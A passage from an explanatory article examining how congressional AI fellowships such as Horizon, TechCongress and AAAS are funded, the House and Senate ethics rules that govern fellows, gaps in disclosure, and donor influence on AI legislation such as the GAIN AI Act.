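Much of the coverage went further than Bordelon had. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), in Fortune's newsletter, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" and compared the fellowships to the nearly $69 million that five technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. That comparison blurs an important difference, because lobbyists for Apple or Amazon are paid to advance their employer's commercial interests, whereas the critics in Bordelon's reporting worried mainly about a philanthropic agenda that might happen to help AI companies.

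On the right, the Daily Caller News Foundation framed the story around a left-wing donor, although two of the four senators it named were Republicans. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* described an authoritarian tactic of spreading fear to justify government control. It also misreported Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, the group behind a public statement on extinction risk, as $5.2 billion.

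Some effective altruists thought Bordelon had accepted the claims of the movement's critics far more readily than its defenders' answers. They pointed out that members of the movement had written at length about the questions Venkatasubramanian asked. Others thought the questions about investments and board seats were fair, and that people with less reason to trust Open Philanthropy were entitled to ask them.

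### AAAS and the AI companies

The December article was about a program with a much longer record and a more obvious conflict of interest. AAAS had assembled a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows for Congress, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the program's funding, roughly enough to pay for two of the six fellows. All five companies had a direct commercial interest in the laws Congress was considering.

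The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI and remained close to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports, citing Politico, that Mundie, an AAAS member, proposed the program to the association's chief executive, Sudip Parikh, over dinner in July 2023. Within weeks, AAAS had decided to send six experts to Congress before the end of the year. Mundie told Politico that he had acted on his own initiative and had not discussed the program with any company he worked for, although he had told friends about it.

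AAAS then moved very fast. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was one of the six. According to slides from a later talk (Wagstaff, 2026), Wagstaff had a panel interview on August 15, received a job offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30. Horizon's process, by comparison, takes most of a year. AAAS's speed was useful to Congress, which was already holding hearings on AI, but it left little time to debate who should pay.

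The six don't look like a team picked by the industry. Wagstaff lists one colleague with a background at Microsoft and Meta and another who had been at Google, alongside people from Stanford, the National Institutes of Health and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation concerned with AI's long-term effects. Wagstaff worked for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, analysing proposed AI legislation as well as bills on NASA, commercial space and aviation. However independent her analysis was, the AI work is the difficulty, because companies with an interest in that legislation were helping to fund the program that placed her in Kelly's office.

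AAAS acknowledged to Politico that this program was unique in drawing on a consortium of leading AI companies. This matters because AAAS's best defence is its record, which it built largely under other arrangements. Pooling the companies' money with other funds offers some protection, since no fellow owes the job to a single firm. It helps less when the firms want the same thing, as they might on a bill to make them all liable for harm their models cause.

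In the December article, Travis Moore set TechCongress apart by saying that it takes no corporate money and avoids fellowships devoted to a single technology. A donor who pays for an AI fellow ensures that the host office will spend time on AI, whatever the fellow's views, while an office with a general technologist can move that person to privacy or broadband when those bills come up. Moore's ban on corporate money would have kept Microsoft and OpenAI out of the AAAS program, but it would not have addressed the October complaints, because Open Philanthropy is not a corporation.

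## How independent are fellows of the people who fund them?

A donor can affect a fellow's work without telling the fellow what to do, by influencing who gets a fellowship, what fellows learn in training, which offices they join or which jobs they hope to get afterwards. The programs have some safeguards against each of these, and Congress has its own rules for fellows whose pay comes from outside. Most of these protections work better against a company that wants a particular bill than against a philanthropist who wants government to take certain risks more seriously.

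### Influence without instructions

Guidance that the House Committee on Ethics first issued in 1990 gives members the right to select or approve the people who work in their offices. But an office chooses from a list that the program draws up before the office meets any candidates. If everyone on that list shares a donor's view of AI, the office will get a fellow with that view whoever it picks. Horizon denies screening for ideology, though the organisers of its first class asked for "alignment" with Open Philanthropy's priorities. TechCongress removes names from applications in the first round, which guards against favouring friends. Reviewers could still favour a particular opinion, because applicants also write a policy memo that may reveal their views.

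Training is harder for a host to check. It gives fellows who have never worked in policy a first idea of who matters in Washington and whom to trust. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon doesn't "impart policy positions on fellows". Even if that is true, newcomers can still learn from the choice of speakers which problems serious people work on. TechCongress sends its fellows to both civil society groups and technology companies during orientation, so they at least hear from people who disagree.

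Once a fellow is in place, the host office directs the work, and a chief of staff can take the fellow off AI even on the first day. This safeguard is weaker for technical advice. Suppose a senator wants companies to report on their most powerful models and asks the fellow how much computing power should trigger the requirement. The answer depends partly on how dangerous the fellow thinks such models are, and an office that took a fellow because nobody there understood AI may not notice that part of the advice is opinion.

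Supervisors cannot control where fellows hope to work next. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Some of those employers have an interest in the bills a fellow handles, and others depend on the same donors as the fellowship. Open Philanthropy, for example, was also the main funder of the Georgetown think tank where Zwetsloot used to work. A fellow who wants a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with the funder, even if no one tells them to.

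Senate rules are loosest early in a job search. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *U.S. Senate Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026), staff must avoid conflicts of interest throughout, and they may not use Senate resources to look for work or tie an official action to the promise of a job. But they must tell their senator and, where needed, step back from work involving the prospective employer only once they are considering an actual offer. An early-career TechCongress fellow serves eleven months and may get an offer only near the end, after most of their work is done.

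Horizon also screens its donors. Zwetsloot said its policy is to refuse money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes". That would exclude a chip company that offered to pay for a fellow to fight export controls, but not Open Philanthropy, which openly wanted more people in government thinking about the long-term effects of AI and could pursue that goal without asking for a particular bill. Horizon judges donors' motives itself, and outsiders can't review those judgments without knowing who the donors are.

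### The bar on work that benefits a sponsor

The commission behind the House ban on unofficial office accounts wanted a "wall" between official and private money. Fellowships are an exception to the ban, but under the House Committee on Ethics manual, an office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsoring organisation or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, apart from what the fellow learns.

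The manual gives the example of a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her while she works for the House Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she stays away from legislation that will directly benefit the company. The example leaves out indirect benefits, so it is more lenient than the rule it illustrates.

Horizon sells nothing and says it takes no policy positions, so hardly any bill could benefit it as a sponsor. Its donors would have more to gain, but the House rule doesn't mention a sponsor's donors. The rule would therefore restrict the drug company's scientist much more than a Horizon fellow whose ultimate funder had money in an AI company.

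Enforcement is also weak. Fellows with outside pay aren't House employees, and the manual says House rules technically cannot be enforced against non-employees. The committee recommends that offices hold these fellows to the rules anyway. The member may have to answer for what a fellow does in the member's name.

The Senate's restrictions on fellows depend on where the sponsor's money comes from. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows whose funding comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. A later passage in the same guidance is broader and bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funds their program. Taken literally, that passage would bar the American Veterinary Medical Association's fellows from working on animal health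 in the Senate, and the strict-sounding standard that POGO's Tim Stretton set out in 2023 would already apply there.

POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* describes a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society while working for the Senate energy committee on a major energy bill in 2016. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that ended up in the bill. The fellow wrote on the society's blog about working on the bill and its amendments, Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name, and he later joined the committee's staff. POGO said this appeared to violate Senate rules. The society said it kept its fellows at arm's length and complied with the rules. Nobody seems to have hidden anything, which suggests the people involved saw nothing wrong.

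If the narrower Senate wording is the working rule, it matters a great deal whether one person provides most of a program's money. Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's first class, which included a fellow in Senator Heinrich's office. Whether the rule restricted that fellow depends on what counts as an "interest", which the guidance doesn't define. A financial stake in an AI company surely would count, but a sincere belief that AI is dangerous might not.

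### What the disclosure forms leave out

A Senate supervisor must report a fellow's outside pay when the fellow starts, every quarter after that, and when the fellow leaves. POGO examined 442 of these reports, filed between April 2016 and July 2018, and found that about 14% didn't name the payer. AAAS's alumni directory listed 230 Senate placements from 2008 to 2018, but only 42% of those fellows had submitted even one of the two required forms. These figures are eight years old, and compliance may have improved. At the time, anyone who wanted to check the forms had to visit a Senate office and read them on paper.

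A completed form can still misstate who pays a fellow. *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton's testimony to a House committee, describes a fellow who named AAAS as the source of pay when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' group that makes policy recommendations on its members' behalf.

Stretton wanted the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rules, both chambers to publish the forms online, and Congress to bar former fellows from lobbying their old offices for a year. He offered POGO's fellowship, which ran in 2018 and 2019, as a model. Its fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and POGO's staff could talk to them only about matters such as pay and paperwork. Horizon allows more contact, checking in occasionally to offer professional support and career advice. Fellows probably welcome this, but it also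 maintains the relationship that POGO tried to suspend.

Stretton also answered the objection that an expert who can't work on their own subject is of little use to an office. He said fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to give Congress free labour. That fits the rules Congress wrote, which treat fellows as learners, but it is hard to reconcile with why offices take AI fellows, which is to have advisers who can explain AI to them.

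Fellows' personal investments are a separate problem, because an engineer who leaves an AI company may keep its stock. TechCongress requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, including any from the finances of partners and dependents. The Senate requires a financial disclosure report only from fellows who serve more than 60 days and earn at least a set rate ($150,160 in 2025). A standard Horizon fellow on $130,000 falls below that rate even with the $17,000 paid in place of benefits, but a senior fellow on $190,000 would have to file. A standard fellow in a senator's personal office could therefore own a lot of OpenAI stock without publicly reporting it.

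### Who pays for Horizon?

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. The grant-search service Grantable has compiled the grants to Horizon from funders' tax filings for 2022 to 2024. They total $30.1 million from eleven grantmakers.

| Source of the money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11,837,990 | 39.4% |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $100,000 | 0.3% |
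| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 25.0% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 21.5% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 11.3% |
| Two smaller sponsors of donor-advised funds | $305,000 | 1.0% |
| Four other named organisations | $454,741 | 1.5% |

The eleven funders contributed very unequal shares of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and Open Philanthropy's action fund together gave about 40%. Four other named organisations gave 1.5% between them, including Giving What We Can, which two of effective altruism's founders set up. Nearly all the rest, about 59%, came through sponsors of donor-advised funds.

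A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the charity should send the money. The charity's tax filing then names the charity as the giver, so a reader of the filing can't tell whose account a grant came from, though Horizon may well know. The stated purposes don't help either. For example, National Philanthropic Trust listed only "health" as the purpose of its $7.5 million grant to a program for AI and biotechnology experts.

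Some of the money behind these accounts may be Open Philanthropy's. Zwetsloot has said that Open Philanthropy provided launch grants when Horizon became a separate organisation in 2022. But the only grant under Open Philanthropy's name that year is $100,000 from the action fund, while Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million. The launch grants probably came through the community foundation, unless Good Ventures paid them a year later. If Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about $3.1 million of the donor-advised money, they would have provided more than half of the total.

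Other evidence supports Horizon's claim. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as a supporter in 2023. The fund isn't listed in the compilation, so it may be one of the donors behind the sponsors' names. People who give to Horizon directly aren't listed either. The couple's share of the recorded money could therefore be anywhere from 40% to more than 98%, and Horizon's statement would be literally true at either end of that range.

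The compilation lists no grant from Good Ventures for 2024, and about 97% of that year's money came through donor-advised funds. This could mean that Horizon had found new supporters, that the same supporters had changed how they gave, or that a large grant from 2023 was meant to last several years.

The totals are a better guide than the figures for any single year. Horizon's accounts for 2023, as Cause IQ reports them, show $3.9 million in contributions, a third of what Good Ventures alone is listed as giving it that year. Charities often record a multi-year grant as income when a donor promises it, so Horizon may have counted much of the money earlier.

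Savings also affect independence, because a program that would close without its largest donor would find it hard to refuse that donor's requests. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as a separate nonprofit, and by 2024 it had $20 million in assets. Its costs have grown, but it could probably survive for some time if a major funder left.

Horizon also gives money to the other fellowship programs. Impala, another database of nonprofit grants, lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. The TechCongress grant would pay about three early-career fellows for a year at 2026 rates. These sums are too small to give Horizon control over TechCongress or AAAS, but they make the programs less separate than they look. A Senate form for a TechCongress fellow would name TechCongress. Someone who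 traced part of TechCongress's money back to Horizon would then have to find out who funded Horizon's donor-advised grants.

### Export controls and Senator Banks

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That is evidence against the charge that the fellowship is a left-wing project. It is weaker evidence that fellows are independent of a donor who cares about one issue, since such a donor would want friends in both parties.

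The Examiner's main example was export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. Many effective altruists and many national security hawks support them. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who did work "supporting export controls", and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security who studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue in government.

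The bureau administers export controls and the committee oversees them, so a technical expert placed at either would probably work on the subject whoever was paying. But the profiles show that Horizon fellows handle policies that effective altruists care about, and that some stay on after the stipend ends.

The case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is more suggestive. While his office was hosting a Horizon fellow, it wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

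The fellow had access to an office that was writing an important bill on AI chips. Showing that the fellow controlled the office's position would take more evidence, such as a draft the fellow wrote or a position Banks changed after the fellow arrived, and the Examiner reported neither. Warren, a Democrat who agrees with Banks on little else, signed on to the same concerns about Nvidia, and the article mentions no Horizon fellow in her office. Most likely, Banks already wanted to restrict chip sales and had a fellow on hand who could help work out the details. That would still be influence, because without such help he might have worked on another bill instead.

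Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the work of its fellows is "entirely driven by their host organization". An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree with each other about both export controls and effective altruism, and that some have published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. The Examiner doesn't name the essays, but the account carries some weight because it appeared in an otherwise critical article.

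Horizon's leadership has been politically mixed too. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation and is prominent among effective altruists, once sat on its advisory board. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a board member. Disagreement among fellows is good evidence that they don't follow a party line, but weaker evidence that the program doesn't favor one side, since a program can include sceptics and still send government more people who are worried about AI than it would otherwise have hired.

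### The funder's stake in AI companies

Effective altruism became a bigger political target in September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials attacked it. The officials don't mention these fellowships in the remarks quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

Moskovitz's investments bear on the fellowships more directly. He was an early investor in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. If he still owns shares, their market price can move with the laws that fellows help offices write. If he has given them to a charity, he no longer profits personally, but the charity will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

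The GAIN AI Act, for example, might help Anthropic, because it would give American buyers priority for advanced chips and Anthropic is an American company that needs large numbers of them. The help might be slight, since Sam Altman, among others, has argued that American companies aren't short of such chips. But the House rule covers indirect benefits, and the Senate rule covers anything related to a main funder's interest. If Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic and provides most of Horizon's money, the wording of the Senate rule would keep Horizon fellows in Senate offices off most AI legislation, which is the work those offices want them for.
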